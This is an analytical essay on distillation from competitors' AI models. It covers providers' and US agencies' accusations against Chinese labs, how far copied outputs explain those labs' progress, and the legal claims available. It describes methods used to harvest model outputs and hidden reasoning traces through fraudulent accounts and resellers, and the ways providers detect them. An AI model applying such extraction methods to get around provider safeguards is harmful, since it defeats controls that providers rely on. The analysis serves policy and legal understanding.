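Microsoft's provenance argument, that a developer has to know what shaped a model to understand and improve it, applies to this problem. The claim about improvement is mostly wrong, because a developer can measure a fault and train against it without knowing where it came from. Perplexity didn't need R1's training records to remove its censorship, and NVIDIA improved its student's instruction following without knowing everything that had shaped R1.

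The claim about understanding is stronger. Tang and Yen's two sets of training answers covered the same questions, and all the answers were correct. Someone who read both sets would have had little chance of predicting which student would accept a risk to human life. The most important information was the teacher's identity and character, which a record describing only the text would have left out.

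The same standard is hard to meet with web data. Microsoft can't know who wrote most of the pages it collected, or why, and chatbots wrote some of them. It can still test a source. Microsoft AI increased one dataset at a time to half of the training mixture, trained a model from scratch, and measured how the model's predictions changed. This gives evidence of how a dataset affects the model's ability to predict text on various subjects, but it wouldn't show whether a forum had made the model slightly more willing to take risks. Even with good records, Microsoft could not foresee or fully explain its code-heavy model's late lead on the science test.

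Unlike a teacher's output, web text comes from many authors, whose quirks should partly cancel out. Dong and colleagues found that the amount of data from one source matters. Only 2 of 16 animal preferences stood out clearly in the student after training on 1,000 number lists, compared with 14 after training on 40,000. Repeating a small set of lists had less effect than adding new ones, so a developer that tests a small sample of a teacher's text before buying the rest could miss a trait that appears only after training on all of it.

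## How much developers distil from competitors and how much it explains

What a student model learns from a rival's model matters more if developers distil from rivals on a large scale. Since early 2026, American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of doing so. Most of their evidence concerns whether a company collected a model's outputs. The evidence that the company trained on those outputs is much weaker, since people also use models such as Claude to write software or answer customers. Even proof of training wouldn't show how much the outputs improved the finished model, because the developer might have done nearly as well with its own RL or another teacher. In public, people often draw conclusions about the finished model's quality directly from the number of outputs collected.

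### What the providers counted

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for use in RL, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
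| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools |

MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1%. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that hid their customers' identities.

Anthropic says it made each attribution with high confidence. It relied on network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Any heavy user might do that, so the switch is better evidence of central coordination than of what MiniMax did with the answers.

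Outsiders can't check Anthropic's count of the exchanges, because its account doesn't include the logs. Even SCSP, an American think tank that wants to protect the country's lead in AI, treats such figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as allegations by the providers rather than verified counts.

The later figures are much bigger. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude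 models* (2026). Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total reported in September at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. CyberScoop counts seven Chinese labs among the accused, including Xiaomi and Zhipu.

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June count covers 22 April to 5 June and averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all of those exchanges took place in May and early June, at least 122 million of the September count would have to come from the following eight weeks, at about 2.2 million a day. Alibaba's traffic may have more than tripled, or Anthropic may have later traced earlier traffic to Alibaba that it had missed in June. In the second case, the counts depend a good deal on how Anthropic attributes traffic.

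Other American providers have made similar accusations. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work in a 12 February memo to a House committee on China, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood quotes OpenAI's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for doing this. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs and found ways around its access restrictions. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, Lawfare reports.

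It is unlikely that all these companies misread their own traffic, so large-scale collection probably happened, though the exact amounts are less certain. Providers have responded by looking for suspicious patterns of use, checking customers more carefully and sharing warnings with one another.

### What the US government alleges

Three US security agencies went further on 8 September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and training models on them. The models they named include DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3, and MiniMax's M2. The agencies said the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, a weaker charge than saying it ordered them.

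The agencies published no logs, sample outputs or tests of the models, so readers can't check the link between the outputs and a particular model. Some of the details also conflict. The agencies' list of teachers for R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which may explain some of the entries. But Sonnet 4.5 came out that September, and the agencies say this copying ended in mid-2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download without deception.

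This suggests that the agencies combined different kinds of use and were careless about dates, though it doesn't disprove the main accusation. Their claims about individual models therefore deserve less confidence than their claim that the six companies collected outputs at all.

They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek got through distillation. If the agencies mean what DeepSeek paid for that data, the omission hardly matters, since the earlier illustrative cost of $150,000 for a million reasoning traces would be less than 3% of DeepSeek's figure. The omission matters a great deal if they mean what American companies spent on building the teacher models, but no developer includes a supplier's research budget in its own training costs.

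### Evidence that the outputs went into training

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how many training examples a developer collected. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software work. In September, according to Internazionale, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent live customer conversations through Claude and trained on the replies. In that case, one exchange could both serve a customer and supply a training example.

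Researchers' own papers are better evidence of training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 story, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model that coordinates programming agents.

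Chinese military researchers have also trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

These papers leave little doubt that Chinese researchers train on the outputs of American models, because the researchers say so themselves. But the projects are small. Anthropic's count for Alibaba is about 14,000 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project. The papers also describe research models and specialised systems, and a developer could publish such work while training its main model quite differently. The Shanghai team shared some of Microsoft's unease, warning that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

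American developers distil from competitors too. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, gives several examples in *The distillation panic*. When OpenAI's lawyer asked in court whether Elon Musk's company xAI had distilled from OpenAI, Musk answered "Partly." Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. Lambert thinks most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Musk didn't say how much xAI had distilled, but he admitted that a leading company had done it, and none of the six Chinese companies has made a comparable admission.

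### Why a model's behaviour proves little

Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude when asked what they are. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, attributes this to SFT on Claude's text, particularly its reasoning. That explanation is reasonable, and one of the models distilled from R1 did identify itself as R1. But the web contains many chatbot conversations, and a model can pick up the name from them even if its developer never prompted Claude, as Dong and colleagues' results also suggest.

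How much should such an answer count? Suppose that 60% of models trained directly on Claude's outputs sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 20% of models do so after seeing Claude's text only on the web. Someone who initially thought the two histories equally likely should raise the probability of direct training to:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

If the web figure were 40%, the answer would be only 0.6. Nobody has good estimates of either percentage, and both will change as more chatbot text accumulates online.

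The name a model gives itself also doesn't indicate how much its developer distilled. A handful of examples was enough to transfer R1's censorship about Taiwan, so a few stray replies might be enough to teach a model the wrong name. A developer can also use a text search to delete the word "Claude" from millions of copied answers, so a model that never mentions Claude may have learned more from it than one that does.

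Attribution gets harder when the copying has several stages. Lambert gives the example of a developer that uses a GPT model's outputs to train a small program for converting PDFs into clean text, runs the program over a huge number of documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. GPT contributed to that model, but hardly any of the training text came from GPT. A developer might also train on the outputs of an open-weight model that had learned from Claude. The developer would have no record of contact with Anthropic, but its model could still have picked up some of Claude's habits.

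A provider's logs avoid these problems as evidence of collection, because they record who asked for what. To show that a particular model was trained on the answers, an investigator would need the developer's training data or a witness.

### The replies, and who gains from the claims

Most of the Chinese replies dispute the accusers' motives or defend distillation as a technique, and they seldom address the counts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The embassy had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

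After Anthropic's June letter, the state-owned Global Times interviewed Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions. A commentary from Fudan University argues that Washington wants to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

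Chinese officials took a softer line in private. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, they told American officials at a July meeting in Chengdu that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but it doesn't tell companies to copy American models.

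Tian is right about the technique, but the complaint is about fraudulent accounts and using a competitor's model against its terms. Whether that breaks any law is a separate matter. The companies' silence is weak evidence, because a company with a good defence might still stay silent on its lawyers' advice.

The accusers benefit from a large estimate of distillation's effect. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. In its February announcement, it argued that people wrongly took Chinese progress as evidence that those limits were ineffective, when that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. In a June letter to senators, quoted by Lawfare, it warned that the attacks would turn "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. A large estimate supports both arguments and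 also helps officials who want stricter controls. Chinese companies have the opposite interest, because they want investors and customers to credit their engineers.

Lambert isn't neutral either. He has built models partly by distillation, and he worries that a crackdown would hurt American academics and small companies that rely on Chinese open-weight models. His estimates still have an advantage over the agencies' claims because readers can follow his reasoning and change his assumptions.

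### From exchanges to tokens

For his main estimate, in February's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table splits this total by company and adds Alibaba's later count. It also adds a lower assumption of 1,000 tokens per exchange, closer to the length of a finished answer, because Claude's raw reasoning isn't included.

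| Company | Exchanges | Billions of tokens at 1,000 each | At 10,000 each | At 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 34 | 85 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 | 130 | 325 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 | 1,510 | 3,775 |

For comparison, Olmo 3's SFT dataset had 20 billion tokens. The RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* puts OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples from 2025, at about 10 billion tokens, and Tülu 3, a general set from 2024, at about 0.5 billion.

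Under Lambert's lower assumption about the length of each exchange, MiniMax collected 6.5 times as much text as Olmo 3's SFT dataset contains. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, it collected about two-thirds as much as that dataset. Either amount is enough to matter, and Lambert accepts that data on this scale could meaningfully improve a model.

He calls DeepSeek's share negligible for the V4 model it was then preparing. That is probably right for the model as a whole, though 1.5 billion tokens would be three times the size of Tülu 3. DeepSeek's exchanges served several purposes, and some produced only grades, but they could still have helped with a narrow skill.

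The Alibaba row shows the limits of the method. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the total is over 40% of the 3.55 trillion tokens that Microsoft used in mid-training, which is hard to believe for a set of copied answers. A likely reason is that coding agents resend the earlier conversation with each new request, so counting the full length of every exchange would count the same text many times. The US agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" fits an average nearer 1,000 tokens, but it is too vague to rely on.

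A developer would also discard much of the text. If Alibaba kept one exchange in ten, at 1,000 tokens each, it would have about 15 billion tokens. Even under this cautious assumption, the dataset would be a normal size for training a serious model, provided that Anthropic's count is right and Alibaba collected the text for training.

The benefit also grows much more slowly than the amount of text. If each doubling brings a similar gain, going from 20 billion to 160 billion tokens would bring only three times the gain of going from 10 billion to 20 billion.

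### How much the copying explains

Estimates of distillation's effect vary widely. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in April that copied models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

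The agencies' inference from scale is weak, since a company may collect a lot of text because it is cheap and get little from it. Lambert notes that adding a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller model often worked better.

Lambert's main argument is that in RL a model learns from its own attempts, which take most of the computation to generate, so a developer can't get that part of the training from Claude. As RL has grown, he argues, SFT has come to account for a smaller share of a model's final performance. The technology writer Ben Thompson had argued the opposite, that distillation now happens during RL and is becoming more important. Lambert replied that using the strongest models to grade attempts would cost too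 much and wouldn't help much. He thinks copied text is most useful for getting started in a field where a developer has little data of its own, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

Experiments on distilled models partly support this. NVIDIA's R1-distilled models gained a good deal from RL, but they had already been through SFT on R1's outputs, and small models sometimes need such examples before RL works at all. When RL works only because of earlier SFT, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

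The sharpest disagreement is about Moonshot's Kimi-K3. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because Fable 5 came out too late to serve as a teacher. Moonshot could have added some of Fable 5's text near the end of training. The agencies could then be right that Moonshot used it, and Lambert nearly right that it had no effect. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without a training record.

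To measure the effect properly, a developer would train K3 again without Claude's outputs and compare the two versions. The result would depend on what replaced those outputs. If Moonshot could have used answers from a good open-weight model instead, Claude's contribution is only the improvement its answers gave over that model's. That improvement may be small in mathematics, where Lambert says there are now plenty of sources to distil from, and larger in agentic tasks, where he considered Claude Opus 4.6 unusually good in February.

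The timing of China's progress gives a rough check on how much distillation explains. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. It found that the gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, five points apart. Most of the early catching up therefore happened before the campaigns that the agencies date to "at least late 2024", and well before the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Chinese developers may have copied earlier without anyone noticing, as Microsoft's observation from 2024 suggests. But the gap didn't close steadily as the reported copying grew, which is some evidence against distillation being the main cause.

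The best reason to think that distillation matters a good deal is the gap in computing power. Just Security cites estimates that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, while Chinese models have lagged by only about seven months on average since 2023. Something has to make up for the missing chips, and distillation can do some of that because the provider's chips generate the text. Lambert calls it a shortcut to more compute. But developers with less computing power can also reproduce methods that others have already discovered, which requires no access to a competitor's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers this approach.

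It seems plausible that distillation has saved the Chinese developers time and computation, more in some fields than in others, and that several could have built strong models without it. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, similarly argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that cutting off access would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have valuable data of their own.

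## The law on training with a competitor's outputs

Even if a provider could prove that a rival had trained on its model's answers, it might not win a lawsuit. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaching its terms of service and regional restrictions. It had announced no lawsuit by the next day, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Courts have had few chances to apply existing law to distillation, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about scraped websites, phone directories and copied software.

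A provider's best claim is usually breach of contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. US copyright law offers little help, because a model's answers may have no author. A developer that uses false accounts could also face claims that an honest customer wouldn't.

### Terms of service

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect for individual users on 1 January, ban the use of output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms, as recorded in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without its approval. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same clause. Google's terms for developers who use Gemini have included a similar ban.

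These bans don't depend on the provider owning the outputs. OpenAI's business terms, as ConductAtlas captured them in August 2026, transfer to the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in the output, "if any". ConductAtlas reports a similar transfer in Anthropic's terms of June 2025. A customer can therefore own a set of answers and still break its contract by training on them.

To win a contract claim, the provider must show that the developer agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Agreement is easy to prove if the developer opened an account in its own name. It is harder if the developer bought access through a reseller, since the reseller may be the only one that accepted the terms. The provider could then sue the reseller, or try to show that the reseller acted for the developer or that the developer induced the reseller to break its contract.

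Whether the developer broke the terms may depend on what "compete" means. A startup that trains a general chatbot on ChatGPT's answers competes with OpenAI on any reading. A hospital that trains a small model to summarise its own records may not, even though OpenAI would sell it the same service. The definitions in OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 do not include "compete". California law, which applies to most of OpenAI's customers, also limits contracts that keep people out of a lawful business. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that the validity of such a restraint between businesses depends on whether it promotes or suppresses competition. A defendant could therefore argue that the training ban suppresses competition and is void.

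Loss may be the hardest part to prove, because the provider would have to show how much business it lost because of the copied outputs rather than its rival's other strengths. This is as difficult as determining how much Claude contributed to Kimi-K3.

The May 2025 agreement also limits how much OpenAI can recover. It rules out most claims for lost profits, but not those for breaches of the training ban. A separate clause caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, unless there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas, a new version replaced the agreement on 1 January 2026, but under OpenAI's rules an update does not apply to disputes that arose before it, so the older text still matters for copying done in 2025.

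Suppose a developer paid $150,000 for a million traces, and the resulting model cost OpenAI $20 million in profits. OpenAI could recover at most $150,000 if the developer had honestly misread the ban, but could claim the full $20 million if the developer had broken it deliberately. A company that knows about the ban and trains a rival model on purpose will have trouble claiming it made an honest mistake.

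Most disputes under the agreement go to private arbitration, but OpenAI can ask a court to stop unauthorised use. It can also close the account. Neither remedy has much effect on a student model that has already been trained, and it is unclear whether a court would order a developer to delete one.

The same agreement lets customers train on outputs in two ways. They may fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service, and they may build models whose main purpose is to classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell them. A developer could use GPT's answers to train an in-house filter for web pages, then use the filter to choose the training text for a rival chatbot. OpenAI draws much the same line between a tool and a teacher as the swapping test does. A private model that grades another model's attempts during RL is a harder case, because it sorts answers into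 good and bad but also passes on GPT's preferences.

### Outputs that change hands

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that other people had posted online. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that OpenAI's restriction on training competing models doesn't apply to people who obtain such data from users. He reasons that the user owns the output and can release it under a permissive licence that lets others train competing models on it.

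The wording of OpenAI's terms supports this conclusion, even for a developer that has an OpenAI account. The business agreement defines output as the response to the customer's own input and excludes responses generated for other users. The consumer terms use a similar definition. A customer who trains on a stranger's ChatGPT conversations is therefore not using "Output" as the ban uses the term. The agreement also gives no rights to third parties, and OpenAI would struggle to enforce it against someone who never signed it.

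Hartford's reasoning has a weak point. OpenAI transfers only the rights it has, so if nobody owns the text, the user has nothing to license. This may not matter, because in that case the downloader doesn't need a licence.

The person who publishes the data runs more risk. Anthropic forbids customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, so a customer who posts a large set of Claude's answers for that purpose would probably breach the contract. A developer that paid the customer to post them could be liable for inducing the breach. The gap in the contract helps only people who find the data without having arranged its release.

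### Copyright

A copyright claimant has to own the copyright in a text and show that the defendant copied protected parts of it. A developer using SFT does copy the teacher's answers into its training data, so Karim (2026) isn't quite right to say in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that distillation "copies behaviour, not text". Karim argues more convincingly that those answers may have no copyright owner.

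US copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his machine as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that he couldn't, and by March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to hear his appeal. The case doesn't settle what happens when a person also contributes. On that question, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that people can own what they add or rearrange, but that writing prompts generally doesn't make them the author of the output.

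Even if the Office is wrong about prompts, that wouldn't help a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In distillation the developer writes the prompts, so if prompting made someone an author, the company the provider wanted to sue would own the answers. The provider's employees made many creative choices in training the teacher, but they didn't choose the words of any particular answer. Even if a court found some right there, the provider has already transferred its interest to the customer.

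Much of what a student model learns would fall outside copyright even if a person had written the text. Karim cites *Feist* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that copyright doesn't protect facts, and *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), in which an appeals court refused to protect a spreadsheet program's menu commands because they were a method of operation. A student model also learns methods, such as checking each step of a calculation and abandoning a failed approach.

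The result can be very different when people wrote the material. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, rejecting its fair use defence. Ross was building a competitor to Thomson Reuters and had trained its legal search tool on text derived from court-decision summaries written by Thomson Reuters' editors. Ross appealed. An AI provider suing over distillation could also show that the defendant was a competitor, but its material would be a model's outputs rather than text written by people.

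People other than the provider may have copyright claims over a model's outputs. A teacher model sometimes repeats passages it has memorised, and a paragraph from a copyrighted novel remains protected when Claude reproduces it. When the provider transfers its own interest in the output to a customer, the customer still has no permission from the novelist. A developer that distils on a large scale could therefore infringe other people's copyright, though not the provider's.

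Some countries protect text or pictures that US law would leave without an owner. British law gives computer-generated works with no human author 50 years of protection, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. That could be the company that built the model or the customer who wrote the prompt. The British government asked whether to abolish the rule in a consultation that opened in December 2024. In China, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a man owned the copyright in a picture he made with an image generator, because he chose the prompts and settings. In a distillation case, this reasoning would again favour the developer who wrote the prompts over the provider of the model.

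EU copyright law also requires a work to be a person's own intellectual creation. A separate EU right protects investment in databases, but the EU's highest court held in 2004 that the investment must go into collecting existing material rather than creating new material. A provider's spending on generating answers probably doesn't qualify.

### Trade secrets

Under the main federal trade secret statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the provider must identify information that is valuable because it is secret and show that it took reasonable steps to protect that information. The provider must also show that the defendant acquired the information by improper means, or used it knowing that someone else had acquired it that way.

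Identifying the secret is already difficult. The provider's parameters and training methods are certainly secret, but a student model trained on the provider's answers doesn't obtain those parameters. It learns its own, and may have a different number of them. The answers went to a paying customer who was free to publish most of them. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI counts output as confidential information that it must protect on the customer's behalf, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the output is OpenAI's secret.

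A provider could argue that its trade secret is the model's whole pattern of behaviour, which nobody could learn from a few answers. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is a useful precedent for this argument. Compulife, which sells software for comparing life-insurance prices, let anyone request quotes from its website, and a rival used a program to collect millions of them. The federal appeals court for Florida held that this could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, because no person could have gathered so many by hand. The comparison isn't exact, because the rival was reconstructing Compulife's secret database, whereas no complete collection of Claude's possible answers has ever existed.

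Under the statute, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it. A developer that questions a model under its own name and studies the answers is doing something very close to reverse engineering. It may be breaking a promise not to compete, but that promise doesn't create a duty of secrecy. Opening thousands of accounts under false names looks much more like misrepresentation.

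The trade secret claim is stronger for reasoning traces that a provider deliberately hides. A developer that used deception to extract Claude's raw reasoning would have taken something that Anthropic never offered to sell. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says Anthropic reported in October 2026 that people were trying to extract such traces, and that it responded by stopping users from altering earlier parts of a conversation. Measures like this make extraction harder and would also help Anthropic show in court that it had protected a secret.

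### False accounts and computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. A company can sue under it if someone entered its computers without authorisation, or went into parts of them that were off limits, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that figure, but profits lost to a better-trained rival generally don't, so even a successful claim might recover only a small part of the harm.

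The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because that depends on whether a person may enter that part of the system, not on their reason for entering it. By the same logic, a customer with a valid account doesn't exceed authorised access by training a model on the answers. The Court left open whether a contract can set the limits of access or only technical barriers can.

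False accounts change the legal position. The federal appeals court for California distinguishes between websites that anyone can visit, where collecting data probably isn't unauthorised (*hiQ v. LinkedIn*, 2022), and systems whose owner has told a particular visitor to stay out (*Facebook v. Power Ventures*, 2016). Power Ventures continued to access Facebook after receiving a warning letter and got round a block on its network address. A developer that Anthropic has banned and that returns through a reseller under a new name is in a similar position. A claim of unauthorised access is less certain if the developer never had an account and the reseller's accounts were valid when they were used.

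The same conduct might amount to ordinary fraud, since the developer gets a service by lying about who and where it is. But the developer usually pays for the service, so the provider would still have to explain what it lost. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, concludes that the CFAA and trade-secret law are probably not enough to stop state-backed extraction on an industrial scale.

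### Unfair competition

In 1918 the US Supreme Court recognised a claim against reaping where others have sown, when it stopped a news agency from copying the Associated Press's fresh stories. Distillation seems to fit that description, but later courts have confined the decision to a few narrow situations, mostly involving news that loses its value within hours. A model's method of solving equations keeps its value much longer, so the claim may not cover distillation.

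The Copyright Act is the bigger obstacle, because it overrides state-law claims that protect rights equivalent to copyright, which could include contract claims. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social network, against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts. X had relied on its terms of service and on unfair competition, among other grounds. The judge held that X was trying to control the copying of posts that its users owned, which would upset the balance Congress had set in copyright law. OpenAI could face the same argument, because it says that its customers own the outputs.

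The best support for enforcing a training ban comes from *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had compiled a telephone directory on disc. The court assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings but still enforced a licence limiting what buyers could do with them, reasoning that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only its parties. If courts follow *ProCD*, copyright law won't block a training ban, even if no one owns the outputs. Courts in different parts of the United States disagree about this, so the outcome could depend on where the provider sues.

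Chinese law may be more favourable to a provider here than American law. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids a business from obtaining another's lawfully held data by fraud or by bypassing technical controls. In 2025, a Beijing court used the earlier version to protect the structure and parameters of an image model belonging to Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. An American provider would have to sue in a Chinese court and show that the answers it sells to customers are its data.

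### Open-weight licences

An open-weight developer can publish its model under a licence that leaves people free to train on its outputs, or it can add conditions.

| Model and date of licence | Training other models on its outputs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (MIT licence, January 2025) | Allowed, and DeepSeek expressly mentions distillation | None on outputs |
| Qwen3 (Apache 2.0, April 2025) | Not restricted | None on outputs |
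| gpt-oss (Apache 2.0, August 2025) | Not restricted | None on outputs |
| Llama 3 (Meta, April 2024) | Only to improve Llama 3 and models derived from it | Not applicable to other models |
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | Allowed | A student that its developer distributes must have a name beginning with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 (Google, March 2025) | Allowed | A student trained to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative, and its developer must pass on Google's restrictions on use |

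OpenAI thus allows distillation from gpt-oss that it forbids from its closed models. Meta moved in the same direction in July 2024, when it dropped its outright ban with Llama 3.1. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out still need Meta's permission to use it at all.

New licences from some Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Older models from these developers may have come with fewer conditions, so a developer planning to distil from an open-weight model should check the licence for the exact version.

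It is unclear how far Meta and Google can enforce their conditions on outputs. A permissive software licence permits what copyright would otherwise prohibit. But a training program produced the models' parameters, so the human-authorship rule may leave them unprotected too. In that case, Meta and Google would have to rely on contract. They could enforce the terms against someone who accepted them before downloading, but hardly against someone who found a set of Llama's answers elsewhere.

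### Three cases

A startup can run DeepSeek-R1 on its own computers and train a commercial model on the traces. This is allowed on every legal ground, because DeepSeek has given permission, published the model and left no access controls to bypass. The startup would need to be more careful with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was distilled from R1, because it is built on a Llama model and carries Meta's naming condition. If the startup rents R1 from a hosting company, it also has to follow that company's terms.

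The startup also faces a small legal risk because R1 itself was allegedly trained on American models' outputs. OpenAI has no contract with the startup over R1's outputs. Trade-secret law can apply to people who use a secret they have reason to know was acquired improperly, but OpenAI would have to show that R1's answers contain an identifiable secret. Such a claim seems unlikely to succeed against someone using a model that millions of people have downloaded.

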